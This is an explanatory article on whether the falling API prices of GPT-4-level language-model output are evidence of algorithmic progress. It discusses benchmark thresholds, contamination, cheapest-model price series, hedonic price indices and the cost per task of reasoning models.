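# What falling API prices for GPT-4-level capability reveal about algorithmic progress in AI

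## The argument from prices to algorithmic progress

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends text to the company's servers, the model generates a reply, and the company charges for the amount of text in both directions. OpenAI released its model GPT-4 in March 2023. Since then the price of buying output of the same standard has fallen many times over, by 40x a year on one set of PhD-level science questions according to the research institute Epoch AI. (A rate of 40x a year means that the price after one year is a fortieth of what it was.)

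Some forecasters, including Leopold Aschenbrenner in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, treat falling API prices as evidence of algorithmic progress, meaning that developers have found ways to get the same result with less computation. The argument is appealing because anyone can look up a price. But inferring algorithmic progress from prices takes several steps, and an error in any of them affects the conclusion.

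### Tokens, parameters and compute

API providers bill by the token, a unit of text that is roughly a short word or part of one. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Providers usually charge one price for input tokens (the customer's text) and a higher one for output tokens (the model's reply). Analysts often combine the two into a blended price, a weighted average of three parts input to one part output. A model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens has a blended price of $4 per million tokens.

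The model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set these numbers by training the model. The parameters start at random values, and as the model processes a very large body of text, an optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to generate tokens for customers. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference on every request.

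Both activities consist of arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A single addition or multiplication is one FLOP. Training compute is the number of operations used to create a model, and inference compute is the number used to run it. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, two rules of thumb give the approximate amounts:

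Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference compute per token ≈ 2 × parameters

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains where the 2 and the 6 come from. Passing a token through the model, called the forward pass, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the prediction error would change if the parameters changed. The backward pass computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values inside the model, each taking about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. That adds four operations per parameter, for a total of six.

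Training a dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Generating a 500-token reply takes about 10¹³ FLOP, so the developer could generate six billion such replies with the compute used for training. Training on more tokens increases the training compute but not the compute needed to run the model, which depends on its size.

The rules leave out most of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. The GPT-3 paper puts this arithmetic at typically under 10% of the total for the models it covers. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues give implies that the omitted part equals the rest once the number of tokens in the text reaches twelve times the model's width, the number of entries in its internal vectors. For a width of 10,000, that happens at 120,000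 tokens, so the second rule gives too low an estimate for very long documents. Researchers still use the first rule as a standard approximation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to Qwen3 models because they are dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the parameter count must include only active parameters, the ones that take part in producing a given token.

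### Less computation for the same result

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, made an early and influential measurement of algorithmic progress in this sense. Computer scientists judge a sorting algorithm by how many operations it needs to sort a list, but Hernandez and Brown pointed out that machine-learning researchers more often reported record scores and ignored the compute needed to reach them. They proposed choosing a fixed score and tracking how the compute needed to reach it changed over time.

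Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as their baseline. Their copy of it put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and noted when each one first matched that score. To calculate the training compute used, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in a pass through the data and by the number of passes. By 2019 the most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 44x less training compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7x a year.

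The 44x estimate could be too high or too low. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Hernandez and Brown still thought their method understated progress, because it measures efficiency gains only after a capability exists and so misses the earlier gains that made the capability possible.

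EfficientNet needed 22x fewer passes through the training images and 2x fewer operations per pass. Only the second saving also makes the network cheaper to run, which matters for the argument from prices. Algorithmic progress therefore has two forms. Training efficiency improves when a given capability takes less training compute, and inference efficiency improves when a finished model can perform a given task to a given standard with less inference compute. Hernandez and Brown studied training because they cared more about which systems people could build than about the cost of running them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) defines algorithmic efficiency to include both forms but also covers only training.

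Writers do not always separate training efficiency from inference efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by a self-described non-expert, lists three published rates that seem to confirm one another independently: a halving of compute every eight months (2.8x a year), a guess of 4x a year, and an estimate of 3x a year. The first two concern training and the third, which comes from prices, concerns inference, so their closeness is not evidence that any of them is right.

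### Why outsiders use prices

Repeating the AlexNet exercise for today's language models is hard. It requires each model's training compute, a measure of its capability, and its release date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from February 2026, lists these requirements and notes that the training compute is often unknown, so the resulting estimates are imprecise. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes 3x a year as the accepted figure for 2012 to 2023 and finds 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025, in an analysis that also includes the later stages of training.

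Developers are disclosing less about their models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100, and the average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, with training data and training compute among the most opaque subjects. Stanford HAI points out that outsiders can still estimate training compute by other means. The missing parameter counts are a bigger problem here, because the rule for inference compute requires them.

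A company that sells through an API has to tell customers what it charges, so researchers can study prices without any further disclosure from the laboratories. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) assembled a price history from April 2024 to November 2025 using archived copies of Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models. They combined it with Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark to calculate the price of running the whole test. For the most cost-effective models, the price of a given score fell by about 5x to 10x a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attribute the remaining decline of about 3x a year to algorithms.

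Dollar costs reflect several causes, though, as Hernandez and Brown had already found. In the DAWNBench competition, entrants cut the cost of training an image classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a fall of 184x, in less than a year. The training compute needed for the same accuracy had fallen by only 10x in about four years. Cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of the chips had lowered the dollar cost alongside better algorithms.

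### What a price consists of

A simple identity separates the causes:

Price per task = tokens per task × compute per token × cost per unit of compute × markup

Tokens per task is the amount of text the model processes and generates to complete the task. For a dense model, compute per token is about twice the number of parameters. Cost per unit of compute is what the provider pays for each operation, including chips, electricity and idle time. Markup is the ratio of the posted price to the provider's cost of serving the tokens. If a developer wants to recover the cost of training, it has to do so through the markup.

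Because the four factors multiply, so do changes in them. Suppose a provider replaces a dense model of 100 billion parameters with one of 25 billion that gets the same benchmark score but needs twice as many tokens to do so. Over the same period computing gets cheaper and competition squeezes the provider's margin. With invented figures, and every token counted at one price:

| | Older model | Newer model | Effect on price |
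|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2x higher |
| Compute per token | 200 billion FLOP | 50 billion FLOP | 4x lower |
| Cost of 10¹⁸ FLOP | $10 | $5 | 2x lower |
| Markup | 3 | 1.5 | 2x lower |
| Price of 1,000 tasks | $6.00 | $0.75 | 8x lower |

The price per token has fallen 16x and the price per task 8x, while the inference compute per task has only halved, from 200 trillion FLOP to 100 trillion. An analyst who knew how much hardware costs and markups had fallen could calculate this twofold gain in inference efficiency from the price per task: 8 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2. Treating the 16x fall in token price as the efficiency gain would overstate it eightfold.

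Errors in annual rates compound. If an analyst overlooks a factor that halves prices every year, the estimate of total progress will be 8x too high after three years.

The identity does not include training compute, so we can use prices to infer training efficiency only if we also assume something about how the cost of training a model relates to the cost of running it.

### The four premises

Put in order, the argument from a falling price to progress in training runs as follows.

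1. A benchmark score holds capability fixed. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. When a cheap new model scores as well as GPT-4 did, the argument counts the two as equally capable and compares their prices. This fails if developers have tuned the new model to the test, so that it matches GPT-4 there and falls short of it in other work.

2. Price follows cost. The provider's markup has to stay roughly constant, or the analyst has to know how it changed. A company that accepts a thinner margin, or sells at a loss to win customers, lowers the price without any change in what it costs to serve a token.

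3. Cost, corrected for hardware, follows inference compute. Pilz and colleagues describe, for training, a chain with two links: hardware converts money into operations, and algorithms convert operations into performance. The same reasoning applied to inference says that once the analyst has divided out the improvement in operations per dollar, any remaining fall in cost reflects fewer operations per task. The weak point is software that keeps chips busier, because it makes each operation cheaper without removing any, and a correction based on chip prices alone will miss it.

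4. Savings in inference compute show savings in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues do not need this step, since their 3x a year is a rate for inference. Anyone who wants to use prices to forecast how cheaply developers will train future models does need it. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of January 2025, asserts the link outright: shifts in the training curve "also shift the inference curve". His example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, the company he runs. It came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and had an API price about 10x lower, which works out at some 6x a year. His guess for the training curve was about 4x a year.

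Some older evidence supports the link. Hernandez and Brown also measured inference efficiency on ImageNet and found an 18x gain over five years at AlexNet's level and a 10x gain over three and a half years at the level of the stronger ResNet-50. These gains work out to about 1.7x and 1.9x a year, close to the rate they had measured for training. But two comparisons between image classifiers are weak evidence for a rule about language models, and they warned that they had far fewer data points for inference. The premise fails if developers deliberately use extra compute in training to get a model that is cheaper to run.

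## What counts as GPT-4-level capability

The measured fall in the price of GPT-4-level output depends on the benchmark, because different cheap models match GPT-4's score on each one. For the original GPT-4, the best-known dataset gives rates of decline from 16x a year on one benchmark to 76x a year on another. This weakens the first premise, that a benchmark score holds capability fixed while prices change.

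### How to build a cheapest-model series

Epoch AI published that dataset in March 2025, in an analysis by Ben Cottier and colleagues. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a benchmark and a threshold score, such as the score GPT-4 got on it.
2. Go through the models in order of release and pick out those that score at or above the threshold.
3. Keep a model only if it is cheaper than every earlier model that qualified. A price cut on an existing model counts as a new entry.
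4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of these record-low prices over time. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that prices fall by the same factor every year, and the slope gives that factor.

Cottier and colleagues used blended prices. They took the developer's price for models sold by their developer, and the median price across hosts for models hosted by other companies, such as Meta's Llama series. They excluded reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, because the price per token understates what those models cost to use.

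Cottier and colleagues repeated the procedure for six benchmarks, with several thresholds on each, and found that prices fell by between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. The fastest fall was in the price of matching the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of May 2024, on a set of science questions. That trend is based on only four models, the minimum they accepted, all released within seven months. The slowest falls, at 9x to 10x a year, were in the price of matching the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost only $2 per million tokens when it came out, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4.

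The rates also depend on the period. When Cottier and colleagues excluded data from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50x to 200x a year. They took this as a sign that prices had recently begun falling faster, and cautioned that the fastest declines might not last.

### GPT-4's score on five benchmarks

Five of the six benchmarks have a threshold set by GPT-4 itself.

- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general and academic knowledge.
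- GPQA Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level.
- HumanEval asks the model to write short computer programs, which automated tests then check.
- MATH Level 5 is the hardest part of a collection of competition mathematics problems.
- Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Visitors to a website compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rating, as wins and losses do for chess players.

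The sixth benchmark, MATH-500, is a further set of mathematics problems, and its earliest GPT-4 threshold comes from a later version, GPT-4 Turbo.

The table gives the cheapest model to match GPT-4 on each of the five by February 2025, when the newest model in the dataset came out. GPT-4's blended price was $37.50.

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Cheapest model to match it | Its price per million tokens | Annual fall, fitted line | Annual fall, posted prices |
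|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 | 16x | 17x |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 42x | 21x |
| HumanEval | 67% | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | 37x | 23x |
| MATH Level 5 | 23% | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 73x | 32x |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | 76x | 27x |

Each fitted rate comes from the prices at the two ends of its line. On MMLU, the line falls from $66.21 in March 2023 to $0.35 in February 2025, a factor of 189 in 1.9 years, or about 16x a year. The same calculation for GPQA Diamond gives 42x a year, which Epoch rounds to 40x. The last column doesn't use the fitted line. It compares GPT-4's actual price with the cheapest price available in February 2025.

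On four of the five benchmarks, the posted prices give a much lower rate than the fitted line, for two reasons. First, the line doesn't necessarily start at the price customers paid. It starts at $87 on Chatbot Arena, more than twice GPT-4's real price, and at $16 on HumanEval, less than half the real price. Second, the line ends at the last record low, so later months of unchanged prices don't affect the fitted rate. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B set that record in July 2024, and no qualifying model in the dataset undercut it in the next six months. When every benchmark starts from GPT-4's real price and ends on the same date, the range of rates shrinks from 16x–76x a year to 17x–32x a year. Much of the apparent disagreement between benchmarks therefore comes from the curve fitting.

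Two of the scores come from the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, rather than the March 2023 version. The MATH Level 5 threshold is one of them, and its price comparison starts in June. The other is the GPQA Diamond score. Epoch had not tested the March version on that benchmark, so Cottier and colleagues gave it the June version's score because the two versions performed similarly on other benchmarks.

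*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave an earlier estimate that is widely quoted in the technology industry. It tracked the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42% on MMLU. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B reached it for $0.06, a fall of 1,000x, or 10x a year. For a score of 83%, Appenzeller found that the price fell 62x between March 2023 and November 2024, which works out at about 12x a year. He looked only at models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and his higher threshold is three points below the score that Epoch records for GPT-4. Even so, his rate is not far from Epoch's 16x on the same benchmark.

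PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a popular figure from Stanford's AI Index for 2025, that the price of GPT-3.5-level output fell more than 280-fold, from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Those are the first and last prices in Epoch's MMLU series for GPT-3.5, so the AI Index and Epoch figures do not corroborate each other.

### Models that match GPT-4 on one test

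Several of the models that set record-low prices are surprising ones to count as GPT-4-level. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, matches GPT-4's 67% on HumanEval. But it scores 71% on MMLU, against 86% for GPT-4, and has a lower rating on Chatbot Arena. GPT-3.5 Turbo is even more surprising, because it belongs to the older, cheaper line of models that GPT-4 was supposed to improve on. Its June 2023 version scored 71% on HumanEval, so it counts as GPT-4-level on that benchmark from three months after GPT-4's release, at $3.25 per million tokens. Epoch gives the GPT-3.5 Turbo line 68% on MMLU.

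GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond is a low threshold. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives 25% on average, and a model would score 33% if it knew the answers to about 11% of the questions and guessed the rest. Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic's small model of March 2024, also scored 33%, so by this measure it brought the price of GPT-4-level science down to $0.50. Epoch's GPQA Diamond scores have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and they differed from Artificial Analysis's scores for the same models by 2.9 points on average, so a tie at 33% is weak evidence that two models know the same amount of science.

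The error did not matter for long, because in May 2024, two months after Claude 3 Haiku, Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored 39% and cost $0.13. Microsoft's Phi 4, which lowered the record price to $0.12 in December, scored 53%. Including a model that may not belong in the class can change the date on which the price reached a certain level, but it has less effect on the total fall if clearly better models soon follow at a similar price.

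Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was rated 25 points above GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, which under the standard rating formula means voters would prefer it in about 54% of comparisons. These votes are an imperfect measure of capability, because voters can prefer a reply for its tone or layout, and many everyday questions are too easy to show which of two models is stronger.

Requiring a model to match GPT-4 on all five benchmarks at once can reduce these problems. Among the models with all five scores in Epoch's dataset, the lowest qualifying price fell in only four steps. GPT-4 Turbo qualified at $15 in November 2023, GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 ten days later. No cheaper model qualified for more than eight months, so by early February 2025 the price had fallen by an average of about 4.5x a year since GPT-4's release. Gemini 2.0 Flash then qualified at $0.18, which raised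 the average for the whole period to 17x a year.

The stricter test ends at the same price as MMLU alone, which supports the view that GPT-4-level output had become about 200 times cheaper in under two years. It also shows how fragile the annual rate is, since a single release nearly quadrupled it. Missing scores can also exclude capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that cost $0.48 in December 2024, scored far above GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond and Chatbot Arena but cannot qualify because the dataset has no MMLU score for it.

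### Contamination and tuning to the test

A model can match GPT-4's score without matching its ability if its developer trained it on the test. Developers train models on text collected from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers circulate, so the training data may include the test questions. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen by accident. A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without copying any questions, for example by training it on material that closely resembles them. In both cases the score rises more than the model's usefulness for other work.

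Contamination distorts the price series when it raises some models' scores more than others. The threshold is fixed at GPT-4's score, and the models that compete to match it are newer. GPQA Diamond appeared in November 2023, eight months after GPT-4. The original GPT-4 could not have trained on the benchmark's published questions, but nearly all of its cheaper rivals could have. Contamination then lets weak, cheap models into the class too early, which makes the measured price fall too fast.

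Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and adds that using knowledge about benchmarks in training seems to have become more common since 2024. The price declines it measured also accelerated then, from a median of 50x a year to 200x. The two trends may be unrelated, since 2024 also brought many new low-cost models, but the price data cannot show whether they are. Appenzeller gives a similar warning about MMLU, on which his whole estimate depends.

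### Why record lows exaggerate

Keeping only record-low prices introduces its own bias, even if no one has inflated the scores. Because a series of records can only go down, a model that passes the threshold by luck, through favourable random outputs or a well-chosen prompt, enters the series if it is cheap enough and stays there, while a model that misses the threshold through bad luck is left out. This hardly matters with two or three candidates, but when hundreds of cheap models are on sale, some are likely to pass by luck.

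The growing number of models lowers the record price in another way. The lowest of 200 prices will usually be lower than the lowest of 10, even if both sets come from the same distribution. A customer who buys the cheapest model benefits from the wider choice, but the lower price doesn't necessarily mean that any company has become more efficient. One of the sellers may be accepting a smaller margin or running a promotion.

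Record lows are still worth using because algorithmic progress concerns the least computation that can produce a result, and the price of the cheapest adequate model is the closest posted price to that minimum. An economist's price index avoids some of the biases of record lows, but it measures something slightly different because it averages across models, including many that offer poor value.

### A price index for the whole market

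National statistical offices have long had to separate price changes from quality changes for products such as computers. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, Oxford Internet Institute, November 2026) applies their methods to AI models. It combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks, and its main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

Zhu compares two kinds of index. A matched-model index follows the price of each existing model from month to month and averages the changes. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality, then measures how the price of a given quality changes.

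Suppose one company sells a model for $10 per million tokens all year. In June, a second company launches a better model at the same price, and models that good had previously cost $20. The matched-model index shows no change, because the old model still costs $10 and the new one has no earlier price for comparison. The hedonic index shows that the price of the higher quality has halved.

The hedonic calculation uses a regression of the following form:

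log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

Here β is the price premium for capability, and the month effects show how prices move once the regression has allowed for capability. From one month to the next, this gives:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

Zhu reports the results in natural logarithms, so a fall of 0.51 a year means the price is divided by e^0.51, or about 1.7, each year. The matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year, a factor of 1.07. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, a factor of 1.7, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.4. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but better models at similar prices contributed a fall of 0.58 a year.

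So existing models rarely became much cheaper, and almost all the progress came from new ones. The index fell in steps when they appeared. Half of the total decline came in February 2025, when the new models included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and September 2025, when they included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index rose by an estimated 0.05 in logs, though the interval includes both a fall and a larger rise. An annual rate from such a short and uneven period is a poor basis for a forecast.

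The exact rate also depends on how Zhu handles uncertainty in the capability scale. Some models have scores on many benchmarks and others on only a few, so some capability estimates are much more precise than others. The preregistered method draws 20 plausible capability values for each model and combines the results, which tends to understate how strongly price depends on capability. One alternative pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that went on sale at the same time, and another treats every estimate as exact. Zhu does not know which method is right for these data.

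### What happens without the suspect benchmarks

Zhu's capability scale uses ten benchmarks, called anchors, to connect older models with newer ones. To look for contamination, Zhu tested whether models of equal overall capability but different release years scored differently on an anchor. Six of the nine anchors with enough data showed such a difference: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, the school mathematics test GSM8K, the school science test ARC, and two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Epoch used two of these six for its GPT-4 thresholds.

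The test is only suggestive, because models from different years differ in more than their exposure to benchmarks. A more direct test would compare models released before and after a benchmark's publication, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, because almost every model in the data came out after them.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspects. The table converts the results into annual factors.

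| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (registered method) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Uncertain estimates pulled towards the average | 2.1x | 1.4x |
| Every estimate treated as exact | 2.4x | 1.5x |

The range is 0.34 to 0.89 in logs. Without the suspect benchmarks, the evidence for any decline is much weaker, and only the bottom row still has a 95% interval that excludes zero. Under the registered method, the change from 1.7x to 1.4x is too uncertain to establish.

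The ranking of models hardly changed between the two versions of the scale, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the relationship between capability gaps and prices changed a great deal. If every estimate is treated as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable than another typically cost 2.7x as much on the original scale and 1.6x as much on the new one. The average model on sale improved by about one and a half standard deviations on both scales. Because each standard deviation carried a smaller premium on the new scale, that improvement implied a smaller fall in price.

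This result shows that a price measure can be unsound even when there is agreement about which models are better. Someone could confirm that GPQA Diamond ranks GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Phi 4 correctly and still have the wrong date for when a cheap model matched GPT-4's capability. The result does not show how much contamination distorts Epoch's series, which uses thresholds rather than distances.

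### Why the rates differ so much

Averaging explains part of the gap between a price fall of 1.7x a year and one of 40x a year. Zhu weights all models on sale equally each month, regardless of how many people use them, so a very cheap new model is one listing among hundreds and has little effect on the average. In a series that tracks only the cheapest model, that model's price becomes the series' new price.

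Weighting by use can make a large difference. For 56 models with 2025 usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter, a simpler version of the hedonic index fell by 7x a year. When Zhu weighted the models by the number of tokens customers bought, it fell by about 22x. The data cover only one marketplace in one year, and the intervals are wide, but they suggest that the unweighted index may understate how fast prices fell for the models people used most.

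The measured rate of decline also depends on when a price series starts. A series for GPT-4's score starts when the world's most advanced model went on sale at its full launch price. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch studied this effect in *The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report that measures the cost of answering benchmark questions, taking into account the number of tokens used. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, they found that costs had fallen by an average of about 13x a year since 2023. Costs fell by 66% a quarter (about 75x a year) when a level of performance was new and by 32% a quarter (under 5x a year) two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Any study that concentrates on newly reached scores will therefore find faster falls.

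The two studies also cover different periods. Epoch's GPT-4 series starts in March 2023 and ends no later than February 2025. Zhu's main results begin in January 2025, when achieving GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond already cost only $0.12.

Zhu also followed the cheapest models, so we can check how much averaging explains. Among models more capable than the median model of January 2025, the lowest price fell by about 1.6x a year up to July 2026. For models above the 75th percentile, it fell by about 2.3x a year, though that figure is very uncertain. Both rates are close to the rate for the whole market, so tracking only the cheapest models in this period would not have produced anything like 40x a year.

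Timing cannot be the whole explanation either. The OECD has published quality-adjusted indicators of AI prices by André and colleagues (2025), based on model characteristics, prices and providers. Zhu reports that their overall index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 2.4x a year. Over almost the same period, Epoch found that the price of matching GPT-4's scores fell by 16x to 76x a year. The comparison is loose because the OECD index covers other kinds of AI model besides text models, but it suggests that AI prices in general fell far more slowly than the price of matching GPT-4, even during the years of the steepest declines.

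The 5x to 10x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found falls between these extremes. The cheapest-model rates are conceptually closer to algorithmic progress, but they are also the most easily distorted by inflated scores, launch premiums and the choice of starting date. A forecaster who treats 40x or 50x a year as a general law is extrapolating from the first two years after a breakthrough.

### The cheapest GPT-4-level model in 2026

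Gemini 2.0 Flash, which passed all five of GPT-4's thresholds, cost $0.10 per million input tokens at its launch in February 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a preprint on the economics of the market, gives the same price for early 2026. This is an example of Zhu's finding that, across the market, the price of an existing model tends to stay the same.

Cheaper models were available by then. On 28 March 2026 Du collected prices for 318 models on OpenRouter, and the lowest were $0.01 per million input tokens, for models from Liquid. We can't tell from the price whether these models match GPT-4 on any particular benchmark. A cautious conclusion is that GPT-4-level output cost no more than $0.18 at the blended price in early 2026, and possibly much less.

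Later in the year, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 81.25% on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, compared with GPT-4's 33%, at a price of $0.0004 a question. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of Emberson and Roodman's report, cites this example. At GPT-4's original input price of $30 per million tokens, $0.0004 would have bought 13 tokens, too few to read the question.

GPT-4's scores are now too low a threshold to show much further progress. When the cheapest products on the market already exceed it, a developer can improve them a great deal without changing the price of GPT-4-level output. That price can then fall only if a company sells an even cheaper product, which would save buyers a few cents per million tokens.

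## Price per token and price per completed task

Customers pay for the tokens a model uses to produce an answer, so a lower price per token reduces the price of an answer by the same proportion only if successive models use about the same number of tokens. This was roughly true of the chatbots of 2023. It became a poor assumption in late 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely used reasoning model, because providers charge for reasoning tokens as output.

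### Why a token is a poor unit

Artificial Analysis ran o1 and the older GPT-4o on the same seven benchmarks. According to *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, o1 generated more than 44 million tokens and GPT-4o about 5.5 million. At the same price per token, o1's output would have cost about eight times as much.

A difference of that size can easily outweigh a price cut. In the following example, which uses invented prices, a new model costs half as much per token as an old one but generates eight times as many tokens to answer the same question.

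| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $2 | $1 |
| Price per million output tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Blended price per million tokens | $4 | $2 |
| Input tokens in the question | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Output tokens in the answer | 500 | 4,000 |
| Price of 1,000 questions | $7 | $21 |

The blended price per token has halved, but the price of completing the task has tripled. This is partly because the blended price assumes three input tokens for every output token, whereas the new model produces four output tokens for every input token. Most of its bill therefore comes from output tokens, which are more expensive.

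Tokens also differ in size, because each model has a tokenizer, a program that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers can cut the same text differently. If one company's tokenizer turns a document into 1,300 tokens and another's turns it into 1,600, the second company charges 23% more to read it at the same price per token. A company can also raise the price of a page by switching to a tokenizer that produces smaller tokens, even if its price per token stays the same.

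Cottier and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their token-price study, and for the models they kept, they also checked the cost of running the whole evaluation. In one case, the token price fell 400x a year but the evaluation cost fell 200x a year. This implies that the number of tokens used per evaluation roughly doubled each year, even without reasoning models.

Leaving out reasoning models avoids the worst of the distortion but also excludes much of what developers have done since 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter essay, concedes that the earlier study "isn't ideal evidence" on the cost of reaching a given capability, partly because it ignores tasks where longer output has real value.

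### Cost at a fixed score

Reasoning models create a second difficulty, because one model no longer has a single score. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier pointed out that these models do better on many tasks the more a user spends on running them. Customers can often choose an effort setting, and a higher setting makes the model do more reasoning and usually gives a better result.

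METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a definition that allows for this. Let s(x) be the score a model reaches when the user spends x on running it. For a target score s̄, the expenditure at fixed score is

x = s⁻¹(s̄)

or, in words, the smallest amount of money that gets the model to the target. If the model can't reach the target at any price, the measure has no finite value. A cheapest-model series can then record this amount instead of the price per token.

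Turning down the effort setting on an existing model lowers both its cost and its score, so it doesn't count as progress under this definition. The series falls when a new model or a price cut makes the same score cheaper to reach. The definition also separates the price of a given task from a customer's total bill, which can grow because customers hand over longer tasks. The cost of testing the newest models has stayed flat or risen, as Gundlach and colleagues found, while older levels of performance became cheaper.

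Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort got about the same score with 5 million. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about 3x over those eight months, or about 5x a year.

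Here the price per token rose while the price per task fell. GPT-5.2 used 8.6x fewer tokens and completed the task for a third of the money, so its price per output token was almost 3x as high. Two models from the same company, compared on one benchmark, are too few to establish a trend.

### Emberson and Roodman's estimate

In the broadest measurement of this kind, Emberson and Roodman found a fall of 13x a year, using five benchmarks with data from 2023 onwards. FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school competition, test mathematics. GPQA Diamond tests science, and Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles test skill at games.

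Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance on each benchmark at each point in time. According to Zhu, they searched across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Their estimate can therefore compare a strong model at low effort with a weaker model at high effort, as with GPT-5.2 and o4-mini on FrontierMath.

The cost of a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter. After four quarters, 0.53⁴, or about 8%, of the original cost remains, which gives the 13x. Pplware reports falls of 39% to 43% a quarter for the games and 50% to 52% for mathematics, or about 7x to 9x and 16x to 19x a year. The 13x is only approximate, because a difference of a few percentage points a quarter becomes large over a year.

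In individual cases, prices can fall much faster than the average. OpenAI's o3 reached a performance level of 75% on GPQA Diamond at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Emberson and Roodman set 0% at the score expected from guessing, so this level corresponds to 25 + 0.75 × 75 = 81.25% correct answers. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same level for $0.0004 per question, a fall of 725x, or at least 80x a year. Pplware dates o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. The full o3 followed in April, and counting from then makes the fall faster.

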